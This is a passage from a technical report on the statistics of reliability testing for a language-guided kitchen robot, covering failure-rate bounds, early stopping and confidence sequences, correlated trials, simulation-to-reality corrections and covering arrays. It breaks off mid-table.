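Setting U to zero gives the Clopper-Pearson bound. With 300 trials and no failures, raising U to 0.5 lowers the bound on the failure rate from 0.99% to 0.76%. Vincent and colleagues show that, among all lower bounds on the success rate at the same confidence, this one underestimates the true rate the least on average.

The drawback is that two teams with identical results will publish different bounds, because U is random. If U exceeds 0.95, the formula for a run with no failures gives a failure rate of zero. The long-run guarantee still holds, because those cases are part of the permitted 5%, but a random draw doesn't justify telling a customer that the robot never fails. The Clopper-Pearson bound is better for a published safety claim.

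A bound can be correct but too loose to be useful, as in "at most 100% of requests fail." Vincent and colleagues therefore measure tightness as well as confidence. They define shortage as how far the lower bound on the success rate falls below the true rate. The average shortage over repeated studies depends on the unknown true rate, so they use the largest average across all possible rates, which they call the maximum expected shortage. A tester can fix any two of confidence, tightness and number of trials, and their software computes the third.

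One test of the method used a robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. In 50 trials with another red object in view, it succeeded four times. In 50 trials with other objects but nothing else red, it succeeded 38 times. The lower bounds on the success rate were 3.5% and 64.1%, with a maximum expected shortage of 11.8 percentage points. The second bound is high enough for a buyer who needs a 60% success rate, but the trials don't support guaranteeing the observed rate of 76%.

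Vincent and colleagues checked the bounds in simulation against success rates measured over 1,000 trials. They changed the colours in five tasks and computed 100 bounds per task, each from 40 trials. For each task, between 90 and 97 of the 100 bounds were correct, reasonably close to the intended 95. The colour changes greatly reduced the success rate on two tasks and had little effect on the other three, with no obvious reason for the difference.

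Later researchers have tried to learn more from each physical trial. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) develops confidence intervals for real-world performance that combine a few physical trials with many simulated ones. The kitchen robot's developers can't simply add their 3,000 simulated trials to the 300 physical ones, because the robot may fail at a different rate in simulation than in reality. Other researchers have worked on methods that let testers stop as soon as they have enough evidence.

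### Looking at the results early

Physical trials are slow, so developers naturally look at the results as they come in. This doesn't make the bound less reliable as long as no trial has failed. Suppose the true failure rate is 1%. The bound from a run without failures falls below 1% only when the run reaches 299 trials. To publish a bound that is too low, the developers must first get through those 299 trials without a failure, which happens less than 5% of the time. Checking after every trial doesn't raise that probability, because every longer run without failures begins with the same 299 trials.

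The plan must also state what happens at the first failure. The developers could plan to stop there and use the clean run before it. If the failure comes at trial 200, the 199 clean trials give a valid bound of 1.5%. Or they could plan to run all 300 trials and use the Clopper-Pearson bound. They can't wait for the results and then choose whichever bound is lower.

Starting the count again after each failure is worse. Suppose a robot fails on 1.5% of requests, and a team runs simulated trials until it gets 299 successes in a row. The team has more than a one-in-three chance of getting such a run within the budget of 3,000 trials, and is certain to get one if the budget is unlimited. It would then wrongly announce that the failure rate is below 1%.

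Less blatant versions of the same mistake are easy to make. Suppose the developers want to show a failure rate below 5%. They plan 59 trials with no failures allowed, but one fails, so they extend the test to 93 trials, where one failure is acceptable. Each test on its own would wrongly pass a robot with a 5% failure rate just under 5% of the time. The two-stage procedure passes it 7.5% of the time, because the robot gets a second chance. If the developers allow a second extension, to 124 trials with two failures, the figure rises to 9.3%. A tester who keeps running trials and recomputing the Clopper-Pearson bound indefinitely is certain to see it fall below the true rate eventually.

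### Bounds that stay valid at every look

An ordinary 95% bound has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, but only at a number of trials fixed in advance. A 95% confidence sequence removes this restriction by giving a bound for each number of trials, with at most a 5% chance that any of them is wrong. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains the difference by the position of "for all n", which is inside the probability statement for a confidence sequence and outside it for an ordinary bound. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) traces the idea to 1967 work by Darling and Robbins.

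*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this guarantee is both sufficient and necessary for early stopping. If all the bounds are correct together at least 95% of the time, then the one at which the tester stops is correct at least that often, whatever the reason for stopping. The guarantee is necessary because the final bound must be reliable under every stopping rule, including the rule of stopping at the first wrong bound. A tester would have to know the true failure rate to follow that rule, but under it the final bound is wrong whenever any bound is wrong, so all the bounds must be correct together at least 95% of the time.

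The simplest way to build such a sequence is to divide the 5% among the looks. With looks planned at 100, 200 and 300 trials, each gets a third. For unlimited looks, *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) makes the share for the nth look proportional to 1/n². The infinite sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so shares of 0.05 × 6/(π²n²) add up to exactly 5%. With a look after every trial, the share at the 300th trial is only about one in three million, which makes the bound very loose.

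A betting method gives a better sequence of bounds. To test whether the failure rate could be as high as some value q, the developers imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on every trial at odds that are fair if the rate is q. At fair odds, the gambler has at most a one-in-20 chance of reaching 20 dollars, however long the game lasts. If the gambler reaches 20 dollars, the developers can rule out q. The bound is the lowest rate above which they have ruled out every value.

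Suppose the gambler bets as though the true rate were 1%. Each success multiplies the money by 0.99/(1 − q), and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/q. After 300 trials with three failures, this rules out every rate above 3.1%. The table compares the plans at that point:

| Plan | Bound with no failures | Bound with three failures |
|---|---|---|
| One look, at 300 trials | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| Looks at 100, 200 and 300 trials | 1.4% | 3.1% |
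| A look after every trial, betting on 1% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| A look after every trial, shares of 1/n² | 4.8% | 7.3% |

The betting picture also explains why developers can inspect a clean run as often as they like without weakening the bound. A gambler who bets everything on success multiplies the money by 1/(1 − q) each time, and the resulting bound is exactly 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The first failure loses all the money, though, and the bound can never improve again. Betting on a 1% failure rate earns less on a clean run but leaves some money after a few failures. The developers must choose each bet before seeing the result it applies to. They may keep the lowest bound reached so far, since *Universal Inference* (2019) points out that the running overlap of the intervals in a confidence sequence is itself a confidence sequence.

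For the kitchen robot, three planned looks at the data seem a sensible compromise. They let the developers abandon a bad robot after 100 trials or stop testing a good one early. If the robot fails three times in 300 trials, they raise the bound on the failure rate by only half a percentage point.

*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) uses the betting principle to compare two robots. The gambler's money starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials according to the difference between the robots' scores. If it reaches 20, the testers conclude that the new robot is better, with at most a 5% chance of concluding this when it isn't. Scores can give credit for partial progress, so they often distinguish two robots in fewer trials than counting successes does. On existing records of more than 4,500 physical trials and 2,000 simulated ones, the method needed up to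 70% fewer trials than standard tests with a fixed sample size.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends it to ranking several robots. Ten robots form 45 pairs, and dividing the 5% equally among them means each comparison needs stronger evidence. The method gives each settled comparison's share to those still open and directs new trials to robots that are hard to tell apart. It needed up to 50% fewer physical trials than earlier rigorous methods. These savings apply only to comparisons, so a developer who wants to show that one robot's failure rate is below 1% still needs about 300 trials without a failure.

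### Why no finite sample covers every phrasing

All these bounds leave room for some failures, and no better formula could change that. Suppose the robot always fails on a set of phrasings that makes up a fraction p of all requests. A random sample of n requests contains none of these phrasings with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is above zero for any finite n unless the robot fails on every request.

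If users can choose from an unlimited number of phrasings, no rule based only on a finite random sample can declare "every phrasing works" after n clean trials and be wrong at most 5% of the time for every robot. Suppose n is 300 and a robot fails on a single phrasing, which accounts for one request in 10,000. The robot gets through 300 trials without a failure 97% of the time (0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97), so the rule is wrong about this robot 97% of the time. The same argument works for a larger n with a rarer phrasing, and there is always a rarer one because the probabilities of all the phrasings have to add up to one.

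Added assumptions can close the gap. If the developers know that every phrasing has at least some minimum probability of being drawn, then a bound below that minimum means that no phrasing always fails. For the 7,200 equally likely ways of asking for the carrot, getting such a bound would take 21,568 random trials without a failure. Testing each phrasing once would be quicker, and is possible because the list is finite. Both plans also assume that the result depends only on the phrasing. If the robot sometimes succeeds on a bad phrasing, one success is only weak evidence that a phrasing is reliable.

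The developers might instead assume that similar phrasings give similar results, so that the result for one phrasing also applies to those close to it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why engineers can't normally assume this of software. A bridge that carries ten tonnes will carry nine, but software can fail on one combination of events and work on all similar combinations. The swings between "stove" and "hot plate" are failures of this kind. A weaker assumption, that failures depend on combinations of only a few wording choices, is easier to defend, and under it the developers can cover those combinations systematically.

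A different robot design can also make the assumption true. If the user picks one of 20 tasks by pressing a button, the motor controller never receives the user's words, so there are only 20 instructions to test. But the robot can still fail because of the scene, and the user can no longer give it instructions in everyday language.

### Extremely low failure rates

Developers can't prove that a robot will never fail, but they may want to show that a dangerous failure, such as switching on the wrong burner, happens less than once in a million requests. That takes about three million random trials without such a failure. If each trial takes two minutes, one robot would need more than 11 years of continuous testing, and 100 robots would need about six weeks. Methods that deliberately look for failures can reduce the number of trials, provided the developers correct the estimate for the non-random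 sampling.

Aviation has faced a harder version of this problem for decades. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a computer that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A computer that just meets this requirement fails about once every ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would therefore take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would take 114 years.

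Butler and Finelli then examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to below 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the logarithm of these rates and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement. The last of the 23 would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less.

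The other approach is redundancy. If three versions of a program each fail on one input in a million, independently, then at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Testers can measure the individual rates, but to confirm independence they would have to observe joint failures, which are as rare as the failures they originally wanted to measure. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence would produce. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every version. The same probably applies to a second AI model that checks whether the kitchen robot understood its instruction, since a convoluted request that confuses one model may well confuse the other.

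Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs and are quick to test. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, testing to their flight requirement would take 1.3 years instead of a million. A kitchen robot receives perhaps a few dozen requests a day, so it falls partly within this exception. If a simulated trial takes 30 seconds, 1,000 computers could run three million trials in about a day.

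Statistical error would then matter less to the developers than other problems. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, notes that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, so the doubt now lies in the test equipment and the program that decides whether each result is correct. The kitchen robot's simulator may never produce the steam or glare that causes real failures. An automatic grader that misses a few failures in every thousand requests may hide a failure rate far above one in a million. The developers would also need three million requests that represent what users say, but a survey before release might collect only a few thousand.

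The two authors also say that the lowest failure rate anyone can verify for software depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. For the kitchen robot's 300 physical trials, it is about 1%. Other writers often cite their work for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, but the two say they never proposed one.

### What earlier evidence can add

Developers usually know something about a robot before testing it. They may have tested its predecessor or watched it work for months. The bounds so far don't use this knowledge. A Bayesian analysis does, by starting with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, and updating it with the results. It also answers the question more directly, because it gives the probability that the failure rate is below 1%, whereas a confidence level only describes how often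 the procedure gives a correct bound.

A convenient family of priors assigns probability (1 − u)ᵇ to the failure rate being above u. After n clean trials, that probability becomes (1 − u)ᵇ⁺ⁿ, so the prior is equivalent to b extra clean trials. With b = 1, all failure rates are equally likely before testing, and 300 clean trials give a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.99%, which is almost the same as the earlier bound. The robot then has an even chance of completing the next 301 trials without a failure.

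Littlewood and Strigini show that, under a prior meant to represent ignorance, a continuously running program that has gone 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of going another 1,000. Under the same prior, an even chance of a million more hours without failure requires a million hours of failure-free testing.

A more confident prior gives a stronger conclusion, but developers would already have had most of that confidence before the test. Suppose the kitchen robot's developers want to be 95% sure that its failure rate is below 0.1%, and they have 300 clean trials. They need a total of 2,995, so the prior must be equivalent to the other 2,695. With that prior, they were already 93% sure before they ran any trials. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern. In their example, an observer could believe after 1,000 clean hours that a program had an even chance of lasting a million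 hours only by giving it a 46% chance at the start.

The prior therefore needs its own evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini found the usual sources weaker than they look. If a company's last five products all met their target, and nothing else is known, the chance that the sixth will is 6/7, or 86%. Even that figure assumes the sixth is similar to the others, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between programs. Retraining a VLA can change its response to any phrasing, so trials of last year's version may be weak evidence about this year's. A mathematical proof can support a strong prior for a small program, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real program and surroundings.

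In 2011, the two authors put more emphasis on a different prior, the probability that a system has no faults at all. Good engineering practice is mostly evidence for that, because it aims to remove every fault rather than reach a particular failure rate. Suppose the kitchen robot's developers give it a 50% chance of being perfect and a 50% chance of failing on 1% of requests. After 300 clean trials, they should be 95% sure that it is perfect. But if the alternative is a failure rate of 0.01%, the same trials raise their confidence only from 50% to 51%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the failure rate they assume for an imperfect robot. For current VLAs, the starting probability of perfection should be close to zero, given how easily researchers have found phrasings that fail.

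When neither testing nor prior evidence can support the claimed failure rate, Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surroundings so that safety doesn't depend on it. At the time of their first paper, British nuclear regulators would not let a plant's safety case assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to add separate protection. A kitchen robot could have a gripper too weak to injure anyone, and a stove could have a cut-off that works independently of the robot. The developers could then test these simpler parts separately, and a bound of 1% on misunderstood requests might be enough.

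## Dividing trials among tasks, phrasings, scenes and repeats

The 1% bound after 300 trials without a failure assumes 300 independent requests. The kitchen robot's developers could run the same number of trials with less preparation by collecting 30 phrasings and trying each ten times, but they would learn much less about how the robot handles different wording. If the robot has obeyed "switch on the stove" nine times, it will very probably obey a tenth time, so they would learn almost nothing about other requests from the tenth trial.

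### Four sources of variation

Whether a trial fails depends on the task, the phrasing, the scene and chance, such as a carrot slipping from the gripper. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, and the overall failure rate is p, a single trial has variance p(1 − p). This splits into four parts:

p(1 − p) = V(task) + V(phrasing) + V(scene) + V(chance).

V(task) measures how much the failure rate differs between tasks. V(phrasing) measures how much it differs between phrasings of one task, and V(scene) how much it differs between scenes with the same task and phrasing. V(chance) is the variation that remains when the developers repeat a trial exactly.

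Averaging shrinks each part only in proportion to the number of different values the developers try. With T tasks, W phrasings, S scenes and N trials, all used equally often, the variance of the measured failure rate is roughly

V(task)/T + V(phrasing)/W + V(scene)/S + V(chance)/N.

The first term matters only if the tasks are a sample from a larger set. The kitchen robot has just 20 tasks, so if each gets 15 trials, differences between tasks add no error. Suppose the robot fails on 10% of requests, which makes the total variance 0.09. In this invented case, tasks account for 0.018 of it, phrasings for 0.054, and scenes and chance for 0.009 each. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the measured rate, then depends on the plan:

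| Plan for 300 trials | Phrasings | Scenes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New phrasing and new scene every time | 300 | 300 | 1.5 points |
| New phrasing every time, ten scenes reused | 300 | 10 | 3.3 points |
| Three phrasings per task, new scene every time | 60 | 300 | 3.1 points |
| One phrasing per task, new scene every time | 20 | 300 | 5.3 points |

Users won't request all 20 tasks equally often. The developers can weight each task's results by its share of requests, or draw the tasks at random in those proportions. Random drawing is slightly less precise but keeps the standard bound valid.

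Benchmarks often reuse scenes more than their trial counts suggest. Ide and colleagues examined the LIBERO suite in which a robot puts a named grocery item in a basket. In six of its ten tasks, the item stands in the same place in all 50 starting arrangements, and in the other four it moves by at most 1.9 cm. They then moved the items by 4 to 12 cm, keeping only positions where a separate robot model succeeded at least 75% of the time. Two models that had scored about equally on the standard arrangements now differed widely, with X-VLA falling from 97.8% success to 22.1% and π0.5 from 98.2% to 89.5%.

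Every trial also shares the robot's settings, so running more trials does not average out their effect. π0.5 normally carries out 50 movement commands before it looks at a new image. When Ide and colleagues reduced this to ten, its success on the moved items rose from 40.2% to 89.5%. Li and colleagues found that a modified software library, with the same version number as the standard one, cut OpenVLA's success from about 85% to 30% without an error message. The developers should therefore test the exact software and settings that customers will receive.

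### The design effect

A correlation, ρ, describes how alike two trials of the same phrasing are. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between phrasings. Repeating a phrasing also repeats its task, so for the kitchen robot

ρ = (V(task) + V(phrasing)) / (p(1 − p)) = 0.072/0.09 = 0.8.

If the developers run r trials of one phrasing, the sum of the results contains r variances of p(1 − p) and r(r − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p). Dividing by r² gives the variance of the average:

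(p(1 − p)/r) × (1 + (r − 1)ρ).

If the trials were independent, the variance would be p(1 − p)/r. Correlation between trials multiplies this by 1 + (r − 1)ρ, which is called the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the design effect to the survey statistician Leslie Kish's work in 1965 and notes that it widens a confidence interval by a factor equal to its square root.

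With 30 phrasings tried ten times each and ρ at 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2. The 300 trials give about as much information as 300/8.2 ≈ 37 independent trials, so the interval is almost three times as wide as it would be with 300 independent trials. With 300 phrasings tried once each, r is 1, so the design effect is 1 and the effective sample size is the full 300.

Repeating each phrasing more times barely helps. As r grows, the value of one phrasing's trials approaches that of 1/ρ independent trials. When ρ is 0.8, this limit is 1.25, so thirty phrasings are worth at most 37.5 independent trials. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured this effect in AI models that rated the same item ten times. On one benchmark, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so the ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.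 Having an automatic grader judge each robot video ten times would have the same problem.

The correlation depends on how concentrated the failures are across phrasings. A robot that fails 82% of the time on 12% of phrasings, and never on the rest, has a failure rate of 10% and a ρ of 0.8. A robot that fails 20% of the time on half of all phrasings, and never on the other half, has the same failure rate but a ρ of only 0.11, so ten trials of each of 30 phrasings are worth 150 independent trials. The large swings that Watts and Cui found suggest that ρ can be high for current VLAs, at least on tasks they were fine-tuned on.

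### A bound when phrasings repeat

If all 300 trials of the 30 phrasings succeed, the usual formula gives a bound of 1.0%, which is far too low. Using 37 trials instead gives 7.8%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this substitution a first-order heuristic, because the design effect corrects only the variance and a binomial bound depends on more than that. It recommends a beta-binomial model, which assumes that failure rates vary across phrasings according to a beta distribution. With ρ at 0.8, that model gives 6.0%.

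Both corrections need a value for ρ, and a run without failures provides no estimate of it. The safe choice is to assume the worst case, in which each phrasing either always works or always fails. Each phrasing then counts as one trial, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. A published claim should use that figure unless the developers have independent evidence about ρ.

When there are enough failures, the developers can avoid estimating ρ by calculating a failure rate for each phrasing and basing the standard error on the spread of those rates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a more general version, the clustered standard error, for language-model tests with groups of related questions. It describes the method as a sliding scale between counting each group as a single observation and counting every question separately.

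Reports should also state whether they count phrasings or trials. Anthropic tested its Claude 2 language model on 328 prompts, with five responses to each, and reported that four prompts produced at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But users receive individual responses, and readers can't calculate the rate per response because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Likewise, if a robot report states only that three of 30 phrasings failed, readers can't calculate the failure rate per trial.

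### When repeats are worth buying

Trying each phrasing only once can't show whether failures are concentrated in certain phrasings. Suppose the robot fails on 30 of 300 phrasings, each tried once. It might always fail on 10% of phrasings, or fail 10% of the time on every phrasing. Both explanations predict the same results, but they require different repairs.

Trying each phrasing twice can distinguish a robot that always fails on 10% of phrasings from one that fails 10% of the time on every phrasing. With 150 phrasings, the first robot will fail twice on about 15 and the second on only one or two. In general, both trials of a phrasing fail with probability p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the failure rate and ρ is the correlation between the two trials, so the number of double failures can be used to estimate ρ. Repeating phrasings loses a moderate amount of information about the failure rate.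 At a ρ of 0.8, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 167 independent ones.

The developers could also try 250 phrasings once each and then repeat 50 of them, chosen at random before testing. The first trials form an independent sample of 250, which would give a bound of 1.2% if none failed. The developers would use the 50 repeats only to estimate ρ.

Repeats are also needed to estimate the share of requests whose phrasing fails more often than some threshold, but only if some trials fail. If 300 phrasings are tried once each and none fails, the 1% bound on the overall failure rate already limits that share. For example, if a share s of requests use phrasings that fail at least half the time, the overall failure rate is at least s/2, so s is at most 2%. Ten trials of each of 30 phrasings, all without a failure, would show only that s is below about 9.5%.

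Developers can find out which phrasings are bad by repeating only those that failed. If three of 300 requests fail, running each of the three ten more times takes 30 trials and will usually distinguish a bad phrasing from a chance failure such as the gripper slipping. The bound must still count all three failures, even if every rerun succeeds.

### Comparing two policies on the same requests

To find out whether a retrained robot is better than the old one, developers should give both the same requests in the same scenes. A hard request then affects both robots, so its effect largely cancels out when one failure rate is subtracted from the other.

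Suppose the old policy fails on 20 of 150 requests and the new one on ten. If the developers used different requests for each policy, the two-proportion test gives a z of 1.92, just short of significance at the 5% level. Now suppose they used the same 150 requests for both, and both policies failed on nine, the old policy alone on 11 and the new policy alone on one. The nine shared failures don't show which policy is better. If the policies were equally good, the other 12 requests would be like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to one would occur only 0.6% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Li and colleagues used for their comparisons.

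Comparing two methods requires the same care with reused phrasings as bounding a failure rate. Watts and Cui count phrasings rather than trials. For each phrasing, they took the difference between the two methods' average results, then tested the average of these differences by randomly reversing their signs. Reversing signs is justified because, if the methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. Their comparison on standard instructions had only 12 phrasings, one per task, and they advise caution in interpreting it.

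Pairing doesn't remove chance completely, even in simulation. Li and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT twice from the same 500 starting states with the same instructions, and 4% of the trials had different outcomes because of tiny differences in the computer's arithmetic. They estimate that a paired comparison of this size can't reliably detect a difference smaller than 2.6 points.

### Why a bound for 20 tasks stops there

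The kitchen robot's developers can ignore V(task) because their claim covers only the 20 tasks they tested. If customers start asking the robot to load the dishwasher, the bound doesn't apply, however many phrasings of the original tasks the developers tried.

A claim about new tasks would require a random sample of tasks. Suppose the developers had drawn their 20 tasks at random from everything users might want, and the robot never failed. The sample size would then be the number of tasks, and the upper bound on the share of tasks that always fail would be 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 14%. Trying each task with 1,000 phrasings instead of 15 would not lower this bound.

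Developers usually test robots on tasks they trained them for, so even the 14% figure would be optimistic for other tasks. π0.5's much lower success outside its fine-tuning suggests this. The choice of tasks also makes comparisons less certain. When Li and colleagues resampled tasks as well as trials, their interval for the drop in OpenVLA's success from rewording became more than twice as wide.

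### Saving effort on scenes

A new phrasing costs almost nothing to try, but someone has to rearrange the kitchen for a new scene. If the developers' budget is in hours rather than trials, reusing scenes can therefore make sense. The best number of trials per scene is

√((set-up time / trial time) × (1 − ρ)/ρ),

where ρ is now the correlation between trials that share a scene but use different requests. Suppose rearranging the kitchen takes six minutes, a trial takes two, and ρ is 0.1. The formula gives about five trials per scene. In 40 hours, the developers could run 300 trials with a new scene each time, or 750 trials in 150 scenes. With a design effect of 1.4, the 750 are worth 536 independent trials.

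*Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies* (Anwar, Gupta and Thomason, 2024) tests a related way to save effort. A contrast set starts with randomly chosen test cases and adds small, deliberate changes to each. A change can affect the instruction or the scene, and may or may not alter what the robot should do. For example, a tester might reword the instruction, reverse a direction in it, move an irrelevant object or move the target. The paper measures effort as the total distance, in metres, that someone has to move objects between trials.

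In simulation, a robot arm pushed coloured blocks around a table. A standard test of 250 random cases, scored on success and short paths, required 281 metres of movement. With the same amount of movement, Anwar and colleagues could run about 400 trials if they changed only the instructions. These trials underestimated the robot's score on the standard test, partly because the robot handled reversed directions badly. When told to move a block left instead of right, it still moved it right. Changing only the scenes overestimated the score. Using both kinds of change allowed about 380 trials and gave an estimate close to the standard test's result.

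They also tried the least laborious approach, which was to keep giving new instructions in the same scene until none was possible. It required much less movement but estimated the score poorly.

In a physical test, a wheeled robot followed instructions around a mock studio apartment. Five volunteers each arranged the furniture and wrote an instruction. The researchers added four variations of each volunteer's case and ran all 25 cases three times. A new furniture arrangement required 8.8 metres of movement on average, while its four variations together added about one metre. The estimate soon came close to that of the standard test. Rewording one instruction cut the robot's average progress towards its goals from 100% to 33%.

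The extra trials provide less information than the same number of independent trials, because variations of one case tend to succeed or fail together. If each of the original simulated cases had four variations, the 380 trials formed about 76 groups of five. A correlation above 0.13 within groups would make them as informative as fewer than 250 independent trials. The estimate may also have been accurate partly by luck, since the errors from the two kinds of change happened to cancel. The changed scenes might be as hard for another robot as the changed instructions. Anwar and colleagues compared their estimates with the average on a particular test set, and they make no claim about the true success rate. Contrast sets are therefore useful for finding weaknesses with little effort, but a safety bound still needs the randomly chosen cases.

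*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a statistical model to choose the camera angle, table height and object position for the next scene, with a limit of 100 physical trials. This can direct trials to informative scenes, but the results are no longer a simple random sample, so the standard bound doesn't apply.

### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

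Simulation offers the kitchen robot's developers ten times as many trials, but the simulated failure rate may be wrong. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* presents a method called SureSim that measures the simulator's error and corrects for it. The developers draw a large random set of requests and scenes and run all of them in simulation. They then choose some at random and run those on the physical robot too. The estimated failure rate is

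simulated rate on the unpaired cases + (physical rate − simulated rate on the paired cases).

Suppose the developers pair each of the 300 physical trials with a simulated one, which leaves 2,700 other simulated trials. If the robot fails in 4% of those 2,700, 5% of the physical trials and 3% of the paired simulated trials, the estimated failure rate is 4% + (5% − 3%) = 6%. On average, the correction removes the simulator's bias, whether the simulator overstates or understates the failure rate.

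Precision depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials. With n pairs and N other simulated trials, the variance of the estimate is

Var(physical − simulated)/n + Var(simulated)/N.

More simulation shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. SureSim therefore helps only if the differences within pairs vary less than the physical results do. When physical and simulated results have equal variance, the correlation between them must be above 0.5. In the kitchen example, if a physical trial and its simulated twin both fail in 2% of pairs, the variance is only about 8% lower than with the physical trials alone.

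The researchers tested the method on a robot arm, using about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and added more than 2,000 objects from an existing collection for simulation only. One policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested it on other objects. The other was π0, fine-tuned to put seven kinds of object into a box. Both earned partial credit for steps such as grasping the object. Each comparison used 60 pairs, and the researchers repeated it on 100 random selections:

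| Test | Correlation | Variance of physical scores | Variance of differences | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy on new objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the tomato policy, 700 extra simulated objects narrowed the 90% interval from 18.7 to 16 points. To reach a correlation of 0.7, the researchers had to average each simulated result over many slightly different starting positions, because small differences in where an object stands can decide the outcome of a single simulated trial.

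Simulation gave no gain on the three easier positions, where π0 scored 98% in reality and 93% in simulation. There were few physical failures to predict, and the simulator didn't predict them. This resembles the case that matters most for a safety claim, where failures are rare. If a kitchen robot fails on 1% of requests, even thousands of simulated trials may not tighten the physical bound.

SureSim's guarantee holds for any sample size and any simulator, but all cases, including those run only in simulation, must be drawn independently from one distribution. The experiments met this condition only approximately, because the extra objects came from a different collection. In the test with four positions, π0 averaged 82% on the simulated versions of the physical objects and 77% on the extra ones. If the extra objects were harder, the method would have underestimated π0's score by about five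 points. The kitchen robot's developers can avoid this by drawing all 3,000 simulated requests and scenes from the same distribution and choosing the 300 physical cases from them.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, propose using the simulator only to decide how a gambler should bet on physical trials. The resulting bound is valid however bad the simulator is, because the method allows any bet placed before the result is known. If the simulator predicts the failure rate well, the bound becomes tight after fewer trials. For example, with three failures in 300 trials, a gambler who bets on a failure rate of 1% gets a bound of 3.1%, while one who follows a simulator that wrongly predicts 10% gets about 11%. Chen and Weng have so far demonstrated the method only on synthetic data.

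### Allowing for a gap between simulation and reality

In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) derive bounds for developers who have only simulated trials. Their basic bound on the failure rate is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which applies to the real robot only if the simulator matches reality exactly and the trials are independent. They acknowledge that neither condition ever holds exactly.

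Even a small mismatch between simulation and reality can undermine a tight bound. Suppose the kitchen robot fails on 0.05% of requests in simulation and 0.15% in reality. It will complete 3,000 simulated trials without a failure 22% of the time, and each time the developers will wrongly announce a real failure rate below 0.1%. Without the mismatch, the chance of a wrong bound would be at most 5%.

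The remedy is to assume that the real failure rate exceeds the simulated rate by at most α, and add α to the simulated bound. When Vincent and colleagues varied the uncertainty in a simulated four-legged robot's starting position, the adjusted bounds were reliable as long as the change in the failure rate stayed within α.

Justifying α is difficult. If the developers allow for a gap of two percentage points, 3,000 failure-free simulated trials give a bound of 2.1%, worse than the 1% they could get from 300 failure-free physical trials. To get a bound below 1%, they would need evidence that the gap is below 0.9 points, and collecting it would take roughly as many physical trials as bounding the failure rate directly. Simulation alone is therefore most useful for showing that a robot isn't ready.

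It can also help developers choose between versions of a robot, but the winner's bound needs a correction. If they test ten equally good versions and publish the lowest 95% bound, that bound is correct only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), because the winner is probably the version with the luckiest trials. Vincent and colleagues show that each bound must hold with 99.5% confidence. With 300 trials per version and no failures, this raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.7%. The kitchen robot's developers can avoid this increase by choosing a version in simulation and saving all 300 physical trials for the winner.

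## Covering combinations of wording systematically

A random sample of requests consists mostly of common wordings, so it will usually miss rare combinations, such as an unusual verb with an unusual name for the carrot. To be sure of testing these, developers have to write the sentences deliberately.

A covering array is a set of tests in which every combination of values of any t factors appears at least once. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten on-off switches, which have 1,024 possible settings. Six tests are enough to try every pair of switches in all four of its states, because each test covers 45 pairs.

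### Turning a request into factors

To use this method, the kitchen robot's developers have to describe a request as a set of choices. An invented model for the carrot task has five factors, with the values of each numbered from 0:

| Factor | Values |
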